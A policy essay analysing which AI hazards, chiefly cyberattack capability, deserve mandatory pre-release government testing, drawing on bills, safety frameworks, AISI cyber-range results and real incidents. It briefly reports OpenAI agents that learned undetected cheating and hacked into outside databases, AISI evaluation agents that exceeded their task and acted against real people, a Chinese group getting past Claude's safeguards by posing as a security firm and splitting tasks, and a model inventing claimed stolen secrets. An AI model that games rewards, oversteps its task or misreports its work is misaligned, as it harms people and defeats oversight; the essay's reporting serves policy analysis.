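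Their priority is misuse by governments, criminals and other groups. They see no clear evidence that commercial models with reasonable safeguards are dangerously misaligned, that is, acting against their makers' intentions. They also trace how, in one well-known incident, OpenAI's agents came to hack into outside databases, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, confined them poorly and switched off its standard safeguards. This explanation requires neither a conscious or malevolent machine nor a malicious user, so tracing pathways may produce a list that includes hazards other than misuse.

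The newsletter AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI do not come from any validated method. This argument about legitimacy gives a principled reason to leave a hazard off a mandatory list, which the shortage of experts does not. But it applies to forecasts of extinction, and many other hazards on a broad list are much less speculative. It also risks circularity, because a hazard may lack evidence precisely because nobody has to test for it.

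### Who wants the tests to be mandatory?

Americans for Responsible Innovation comes close to supporting a short mandatory list. Its letter recommends reviews for cyber capabilities and, "at a minimum", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. The reviews would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Federal agencies would buy only from developers that had completed the evaluation and received approval to release the model, and Congress would later create an enforcement office that could impose penalties. But the group also asks the government to consider adding deception, self-replication, automated AI research, risky internal use and manipulation, which would make the list nearly as broad as that of a broad audit.

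Carvao and Gottheimer also want Congress to make testing mandatory. Loesel does not, and neither do Ball and Frazier. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Ball and Frazier propose that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. If CAISI found that the model would endanger important computer systems, it would tell CISA. CISA's director could then decide whether a significant incident was imminent and, if so, use an existing fund to help states, towns and private organisations find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Ball and Frazier imagine a laboratory releasing a powerful hacking model days before an election. Local officials would have had no time to prepare, and the losing side could blame the model for the result.

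In this scheme, a bad test result serves as a warning but does not block release. Officials therefore have much less discretion to abuse, and the test hardly needs a pass mark. This scheme suits cyberattacks because defenders can fix many flaws within weeks. A warning of two or three weeks would help little against a new pathogen, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time.

Ball and Frazier's legal objection applies only to a mandate that the president imposes without Congress. The most plausible basis for such a mandate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. Title VII of the act allows officials to gather information from companies, but Ball and Frazier think that forcing a company to hand over a model would stretch this power too far. Americans for Responsible Innovation would use Title VII only to require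 reports about cyber and weapons risks, which is closer to its usual purpose.

It is unclear whether Congress would agree more readily to a short list. Gottheimer, a Democrat, is working with Lawler, a Republican, but broader proposals also have backers from both parties. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill extends to civil liberties and labour markets. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft included outside audits and was the most comprehensive bipartisan AI framework up to then, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. None of these proposals has become law, so sponsorship by both parties is weak evidence that a bill can pass.

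Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, by Lau and colleagues' count. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the sponsors of a mandatory test will need at least four Republican senators, and Trump could still veto the bill. To win those Republican votes, the sponsors may have to drop some hazards, even if the evidence for them is good.

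## What evidence should put a hazard on the mandatory list?

A mandatory test prevents harm only if several things are true at once. The model can do something very harmful, and the harm would not have happened without it. Testers can find this out before release. Somebody then acts on the result, and acting at that point works better than waiting. A test that fails on any of these costs money and protects nobody, which suggests five criteria for the list:

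1. The harm is severe or irreversible.
2. The model itself adds marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that from existing models, the internet and other available tools.
3. Testers can measure the dangerous capability before release.
4. A bad result leads to an action that reduces the harm.
5. No later point of intervention works as well.

OpenAI chooses its own priorities in a similar way. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a capability most closely if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Safety specialists disagreed about this version, according to Fortune (2025). Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others had concerns about OpenAI, which had earlier promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI's bar for severity is far higher than the one in American laws and bills. It requires thousands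 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a hazard could count as catastrophic there and still not be severe enough for OpenAI's list.

OpenAI's framework attaches safeguards to every threshold, so OpenAI does not need a separate rule requiring action after a bad result. A law, however, can require a test without requiring the developer to act on the result. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a developer could get a poor result and still release its system.

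Hazards that could cause irreversible harm deserve special treatment because learning from the first mistake would not undo it. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, or a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

### Marginal risk, and the choice of baseline

A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if criminals already write good ones and spam filters catch both kinds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes six steps for working out how much risk a model adds. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences against it. The analyst then presents any evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily people could build new defences, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. The paper applies these steps to seven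 studies of misuse and finds six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none of them could show by itself that open models had increased the risk.

An estimate of marginal risk should have a review date, because the assumptions behind it may stop holding. In 2024, the paper rated the marginal risk from open models that find software flaws as low, on the stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. The flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found by spring 2026 put that assumption in doubt, although Mythos was not an open model.

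The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, suggest comparing a model's risk with the level society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by comparing its model with competitors' models, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company a lower score for this.

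Comparing each model only with its rivals can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose regulators pass any model that raises the yearly chance of some attack by less than one percentage point over the best existing model. Ten successive releases could each add 0.9 points, raising the yearly chance by nine points without any model failing.

Still, it is sometimes right to compare a model with its rivals, because holding it back prevents little harm if anyone can already download another with the same dangerous ability. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in roughly this situation if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer.

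A government could use both baselines for different decisions. It should decide whether a hazard belongs on the list by comparing models with what people could get at a fixed date, before models had the ability in question. When deciding what to do about a particular model, it should consider what people can already get elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act uses something like the fixed-date baseline, since a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

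### Measuring in time, and having something to do

Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before training begins, but can evaluate the model only after development and observe its effects on society only after release. A test before release can therefore measure only what the model can do in a laboratory, or what a small group of people can do with it.

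Whether a capability can be measured also depends on who tests it. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a less closely tracked category partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. So a hazard missing from companies' lists may still be suitable for a government list.

Developers can respond to a bad result with measures short of a ban, such as restricting access or adding filters, and with some hazards a warning gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model at its "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold it also requires them during development, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are. Evidence can prompt action even before a final result. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its work on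 monitoring and containment became more urgent because of the Hugging Face incident and preliminary signs that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for hacking.

Sometimes a later intervention works better than anything a developer can do. NTIA's *Recommendations*, from the US telecommunications agency, give the example of restricting physical materials when models help people make dangerous objects. OpenAI made a similar judgement when it stopped tracking persuasion, partly because it thought many solutions had to come from society at large. But a company has an interest in concluding that somebody else should fix a problem, so a legislature should ask who would intervene later, with what powers, and whether they are already doing so.

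### From threat models to real incidents

Evidence about a hazard comes in several kinds, which differ in how directly they bear on harm in the real world.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert threat model | There is a plausible route from the model to serious harm | Whether any model can help with the difficult steps |
| Question benchmark | The model has knowledge that some of the steps require | Whether anyone could use that knowledge in practice |
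| Realistic simulation | The model, or a person using it, can complete a long stretch of the route | Whether real defences would stop them, and whether they needed the model |
| Controlled uplift trial | How much the model adds for one kind of user | Whether the result holds for other users and for the real weapon or target |
| Real incident | The route works outside the laboratory | Whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway |

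Benchmarks rank low as evidence because a score can measure the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability. Uplift trials rank near the top because they have a comparison group. Incidents usually have none, so a good trial can be better evidence of marginal risk than a real attack.

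Testers can use evidence that is easy to gather to decide where more demanding tests are needed. For example, if OpenAI's automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, the company's safety group can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

Demanding the strongest evidence for every hazard would be a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. If a government waits for an incident before listing an irreversible hazard, the test will come too late to protect the people killed in that incident.

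A threat model alone is not enough, however, because a clever specialist can describe a plausible route to disaster for almost any technology. A reasonable minimum for severe and irreversible hazards is a threat model plus a realistic simulation in which an actual AI model completes the difficult steps. For repairable harms, a government can wait for a controlled trial or a record of incidents.

The strength of the evidence can't be the only criterion, because it would produce a very different list from the one most advocates of targeted testing want. Bommasani and colleagues, summarising an international scientific report from early 2025, listed scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations as having clear evidence of harm, and AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as having unclear but growing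 evidence. The evidence on hacking has since become much stronger. Even so, people who want to test for weapons but not for scams are relying on the severity of the harm and the lack of a good remedy later at least as much as on the strength of the evidence.

### What a test is worth

A simple formula shows how the criteria fit together. The value of a mandatory test is the harm it can be expected to avert, minus the expected cost of false alarms, minus the cost of running it:

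V = p·d·m·L − (1−p)·f·D − C

The table defines each term and gives two illustrative cases. The numbers are invented and do not describe any actual hazard.

| Term | Meaning | Severe hazard, good test | Diffuse hazard, poor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| d | Chance that the test detects a dangerous model | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| m | Share of the harm averted after detection | 0.5 | 0.05 |
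| L | Harm if a dangerous model is released | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| f | False-alarm rate, the chance that the test flags a safe model | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | Cost of a needless delay | $500 million | $500 million |
| C | Cost of testing | $30 million | $30 million |
| V | Value of the test | +$225 million | −$129 million |

For the severe hazard, the test averts $300 million of harm on average (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $10 billion). False alarms cost $45 million (0.9 × 0.1 × $500 million) and the test itself costs $30 million, leaving a net benefit of $225 million. The diffuse hazard is three times as likely to be present, but testing for it averts only $6 million of harm and costs $105 million in false alarms and $30 million to run.

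The first four terms are multiplied together, so strength on one criterion does not make up for failure on another. In the severe case, if officials could do little after a bad result and m fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the test would lose $15 million. It would lose the same amount if m stayed at 0.5 but a later check would have prevented four-fifths of the harm anyway, because L should include only the harm that a test before release is needed to prevent. In the diffuse case, the test would lose money even if the model were certain to be dangerous, since it would avert $20 million of harm at a cost of $30 million. Only a better test or a better response would justify testing in that case, so more evidence that the hazard is real would not help.

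The formula partly answers the objection that nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, because a regulator needs to know only whether p is above the test's break-even point. In the severe case that point is about 2.6%, and experts may agree that p is higher without agreeing on a figure. But the break-even point depends heavily on L, the size of the harm, and would rise to about 23% if the harm were $1 billion. Anyone who sets L at the value of human survival can justify almost any test at almost any probability, so the formula can't settle arguments about extinction.

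The formula also leaves out the cost of a justified delay, which would lower the value by another $30 million in both cases. It doesn't account for the chance that a model that passes will get less scrutiny afterwards than it should. It also leaves out the benefit of what regulators learn from one model about the next.

Adding hazards to the list also adds false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the tests are independent, a safe model that faces three of them has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³). With 12 tests, the chance is 46%. If a delay costs $500 million, the expected cost to the developer of a safe model rises from about $71 million to $230 million. To keep the overall chance at 14% with 12 tests, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, and a test that flags fewer safe models will usually miss more dangerous ones. Real tests overlap,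 so the true increase would be smaller, but if any one test can stop a release, the tests on a long list need to be much more accurate than those on a short one.

### The burden of proof

Nobody yet knows most of these numbers for most hazards, and people disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in a 2024 essay quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that they should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that came before SB 53. He then asked three scholars to lead the study that became the California report.

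Bommasani and colleagues agree with Casado that policymakers should concentrate on marginal risk, but they do not side with him. They accept that early rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but also that waiting may make a danger impossible to reduce. To deal with this dilemma, they would count more things as evidence, including historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and attempts to make a model misbehave. They cite ExxonMobil, whose researchers predicted the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Forecasts can be good evidence, and the company that causes a risk may be the one that has them. Their report recommends "targeted interventions" but takes no position on any bill, so both sides of the argument over mandatory tests can quote it.

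Casper and colleagues think that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers prefer to study harms that are easy to measure. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since an opponent might use the documents in court. Some hazards may therefore lack evidence because nobody with access is required to look for it. Companies' safety frameworks lend this some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that only Meta commits to scanning for new kinds of risk after release. OpenAI did include a team effort to find new hazards in an early version of its framework, where it admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

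The paper also compares calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. That argument is weaker because it uses only cases in which the danger proved real, so it can't show how often people who ask for more evidence are right. The argument about disclosure does not depend on this comparison.

Casper and colleagues remove much of the conflict by conceding that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they write that it is also a reason to move sooner on process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence without singling out any hazard. Nine only require developers to register or document something, such as their risk assessments, security measures or shutdown procedures.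 In February 2025, they found nine of the 15 fully in place in the European Union but only one, a government AI institute, in the United States. California's SB 53 has since introduced some of the others.

A mandatory test can be either kind of regulation, depending on what happens afterwards. If officials can hold back the model, the test should meet all five criteria. If the developer only has to run the test and report the result, much less evidence should be enough. In the diffuse case above, a duty to report would remove the cost of false alarms, but it might also remove the small amount of harm averted. The information would then have to be worth more than the test's $30 million cost, rather than more than $129 million, to justify the test. That seems achievable if the results help regulators make rules for many later models. OpenAI already separates hazards in a similar way, putting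 those that do not meet its criteria into "research categories", for which it develops threat models and tests until they are good enough for closer tracking.

Developers may reply that reporting is also a burden and will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers. The first answer is convincing for the largest companies. The second depends on officials needing new rules before they can act on what they learn. After the export-control order against Anthropic, a company may reasonably fear what officials will do with a bad result it had to report.

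Incident reporting also has limits as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues favour it partly because it burdens a company only when an incident happens. But they note that people in other fields often fail to report incidents, such as bad reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it. They suggest starting with a narrow definition of an incident and widening it as reports come in. Incident reports also can't help prevent the first disaster of its kind, so for irreversible hazards, developers would have to report test results and near misses.

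NTIA studied open-weight models while Biden's executive order was still in force, and found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out ever doing so. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act when a hazard crosses one. For every hazard, including unlikely ones, officials would keep a list of warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses. They could require audits of some advanced models early on to gather evidence, but would restrict access to a model only if its marginal risks substantially outweighed its marginal benefits.

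This scheme's main advantage is that officials decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Companies would know what the government was watching for, and neither side could easily change the standard after seeing a result. The scheme also allows for the time governments need to act. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a closed model gains an ability and when open-weight models catch up. If that runway is eight months and an agency needs a year to write a rule, officials who start work only when the first closed model shows the ability will finish four months after open-weight models have caught up. They therefore need a threshold that models reach earlier.

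Warning signs are useful only if someone monitors them, however, and NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. An agency that lacks the staff to check its warning signs will not notice when a hazard crosses a threshold, so the mandatory list will stay short whether or not the hazards are real.

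## Does the evidence justify mandatory tests for cyberattack capability?

The evidence for testing hacking ability is stronger than the evidence for most other tests that legislators have proposed. AI models have broken into simulated company networks, software companies have used them to find thousands of real flaws, and criminals have used them in real attacks. It is less clear how much of the harm would have happened without AI, and how much a test before release would prevent.

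### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

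These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. The range called The Last Ones imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

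AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before, so this is better evidence of improvement. A test result can therefore go out of date while the product's name stays the same. Under Gottheimer's bill, somebody would have to decide whether a version like this one was "substantially modified" and needed a second review.

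AISI also estimates how fast these skills are growing. It takes a set of short hacking tasks, works out how long each would take an expert, and finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

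The exact doubling time is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those six. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure the upper limit of its ability. The direction of the trend is more certain. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and METR's separate software engineering tests imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

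The most recent result comes from Zero Energy, a much harder range that AISI spent five months building with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted weaknesses, and it was much better protected. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed at all, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took five hours, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

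Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarises AISI's many reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had no real users. It ran automated protection, but no security staff watched it or responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. That mistake may have made the range easier, but it can't fully explain the successes, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

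### Flaws in real software

Simulations don't show whether a model can find weaknesses in software that people actually use. The best evidence on this comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

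Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. By May, security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved their rating. In one case, the model built a working attack on a widely used encryption library. An attacker could have used this attack to set up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine.

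These are mostly Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders have questioned them. Patrick Garrity of the security vendor VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reports that the model had rated 91.5% of one group of flaws high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings are real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weaker than it looks because about 2,100 reported findings were still waiting for a fix, and maintainers can probably reject a false report faster than they can repair a real flaw.

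The security specialist Bruce Schneier goes further in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complaining that Anthropic withholds the details. He could be right despite Firefox's numbers, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. AISI made a fairer comparison by giving each model the same network, but it measured whole attacks rather than the search for flaws. Neither critic denies that AI finds many real weaknesses. Even if only half of the 6,202 were serious, about 3,100 would remain. And if Schneier is right that other models are just as good, a test that singled out Mythos would have been too narrow.

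### Attacks by spies and criminals

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have stolen secret information that was publicly available. The attackers got round its safeguards by posing as a security firm and splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

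Models were much weaker then. Sonnet 4.5, with its 16-minute limit, came out that same autumn. People who direct a model step by step can evidently do harm well before the model can run a whole attack alone. A rule that covers only autonomous cyberattacks, as California's SB 53 does, therefore misses real harm.

A stronger case has since emerged with ARTEX, a free program that connects to an outside AI model and directs it through the stages of a break-in. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and other attackers have used it since at least August 2026. Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also used a single backup service to gain access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some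 intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. The developer took the program down in October, but copies still circulate.

British officials describe something similar. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and in late November an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take online services down. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled it. He did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or acted alone, as Martin reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026), and other government statements were more tentative. Not every failure of that month belongs on the list, either. American officials have not linked the outages at Microsoft, banks and the aviation authority to ARTEX or to any cyberattack, according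 to Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*

The two governments disagree somewhat about what AI adds. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, and lets small groups run larger campaigns than they could before. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Both accounts can be true, because AI can let people launch more attacks without introducing new techniques. An estimate of marginal risk then has to count the additional attacks, and neither agency has published such a count.

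The FBI also found that although ARTEX can run on Claude or GPT, attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is capable and cheap and has no observable safeguards against requests presented as security testing. Requiring American developers to test their models before release would have done little to stop these attackers.

A test could have warned defenders, though. The AI Security Institute found that a recent open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 4 to 7 months behind the best models at hacking. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. If a test finds a dangerous new skill in a closed model, defenders can therefore expect criminals to have a similar skill in about half a year, through an open-weight model that no company can withdraw.

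### OpenAI's move from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's own thresholds for dangerous cyberattack capability. A model is rated "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a broad goal.

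OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and called this a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. A company's rating of its own product is usually weak evidence, because the company may exaggerate to impress customers or play down a danger to avoid restrictions. The Critical rating is more credible than most because it obliged OpenAI to restrict a product it wanted to sell, and because AISI's later result fits part of the definition fairly well. The testers gave Astra only a goal, and it devised new techniques to reach it. The fit is imperfect because a well-protected company would normally have people who notice an intruder and respond.

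### What testers can't yet measure

AISI's published results are a poor guide to how a model would fare against a good security team because, as AISI acknowledged in April, its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These omissions matter because the FBI describes ARTEX as noisy. It generates plenty of suspicious traffic, so an attack's success may depend on whether staff can react in time.

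Tests can also understate what a model can do. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve its performance. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor that wants more government spending in this field, similarly argues that the real unit of risk is the model together with its tools.

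Benchmarks also become less useful quickly. A test is "saturated" once every new model scores close to 100%. It can still show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the model is more dangerous than the last one and needs stronger safeguards. Replacements are expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder version of one popular benchmark would need secret, unrepaired flaws in real software. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. OpenAI went from High to Critical in seven months, less time than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has been before the Senate. A law that named a particular benchmark could be obsolete before it took effect, so Congress would do better to name the hazard and let an agency choose and replace the tests.

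Testers also need time and access. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so ten consecutive runs would take almost 18 days, far longer than the few days some testers now get. Running them side by side would be faster, but evaluators told Axios they often share a single connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes these problems to testing being voluntary, because evaluators who depend on a company's permission "have to stay on their good side". This is one of the better arguments for a mandate, since a law could guarantee 30 days and a suitable connection, which no evaluator can demand now.

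A mandate would not guarantee that anyone could do the testing. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. It could not resume most of its work until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If British law had required AISI's approval before release, developers might have waited weeks for a decision. Under a rule like Gottheimer's, the deadline could have passed and a developer could have released a model without the test.

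### Giving defenders the model first

The skill that lets attackers find security flaws also lets defenders find and fix them, whereas a pathogen has few peaceful uses. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. A ban on a capable model, such as the one the US government briefly imposed on Mythos in June, takes it away from defenders as well as attackers.

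The obvious alternative is staged access, in which the developer gives the model first to organisations that protect important systems, then to a wider group, and to the public once its safeguards are good enough or defenders have had time to prepare. Anthropic did roughly this. In May it said that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. In June it added about 150 organisations to the first 50, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

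*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks might have given defenders enough time in this case. That is plausible for companies like Mozilla, which repair their own code, but it looks much too short for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Some months later, Garrity counted 26,153 findings of all kinds from the model, 202 of them marked as fixed in the ledger. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixed, but either number is under 2% of the findings.

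Open-weight models also take about five months to catch up, so most of those findings may still be unrepaired when criminals can search for the same flaws themselves. The delay improves safety less than it could because there are too few people to check and repair flaws. A law that imposed staged access would work better if it also paid for that labour.

Staged access also creates a fairness problem. Somebody has to choose who counts as a defender, and a small hospital or a town council is less likely to make the list than a bank. If the government chooses, it gains some of the leverage that critics of licensing fear. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the White House stalled Mythos's rollout to more firms, and that officials cited a shortage of computing power. Published admission criteria and a fixed end date for each stage would limit this problem.

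### Would it be better to harden the targets?

Some officials think the effort should go mainly into defences. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and said countries must harden their systems (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026). The NCSC's annual report supports his view. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames years of neglect for these weaknesses.

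Better security also works against every attacker, whether they use an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Removing an old system from the internet permanently closes that route to all of them, while a filter on one company's chatbot doesn't stop attackers from using a rival's. If a government could fund only better security or mandatory testing, it should probably choose better security.

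But hardening is slow. The British government admitted in January that it could not meet its 2030 target for protecting all its own organisations from known weaknesses. Zero Energy had most of the protections that experts recommend, and two models still got through, although nobody was on duty to stop them. Tests also help defenders decide what to do first. After AISI's result, the NCSC urged organisations to redo their risk assessments, and Haigh said that none of its advice was new except the urgency. Without the test, he would have had much less to justify that urgency. Testing is also cheap by comparison. A hundred runs on Zero Energy would cost about $43,000 even at GPT-6 Astra's higher price of $429 a run, although building the range and employing the testers costs far more.

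### How strong is the case?

Severity is the easiest of the five criteria to meet. The NotPetya malware of 2017, written without modern AI, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. The known AI-assisted attacks have been far smaller, though the NCSC forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Much of the damage from cyberattacks is repairable, which makes them less urgent than a hazard with irreversible effects, but a long failure of hospitals or power supplies would kill people.

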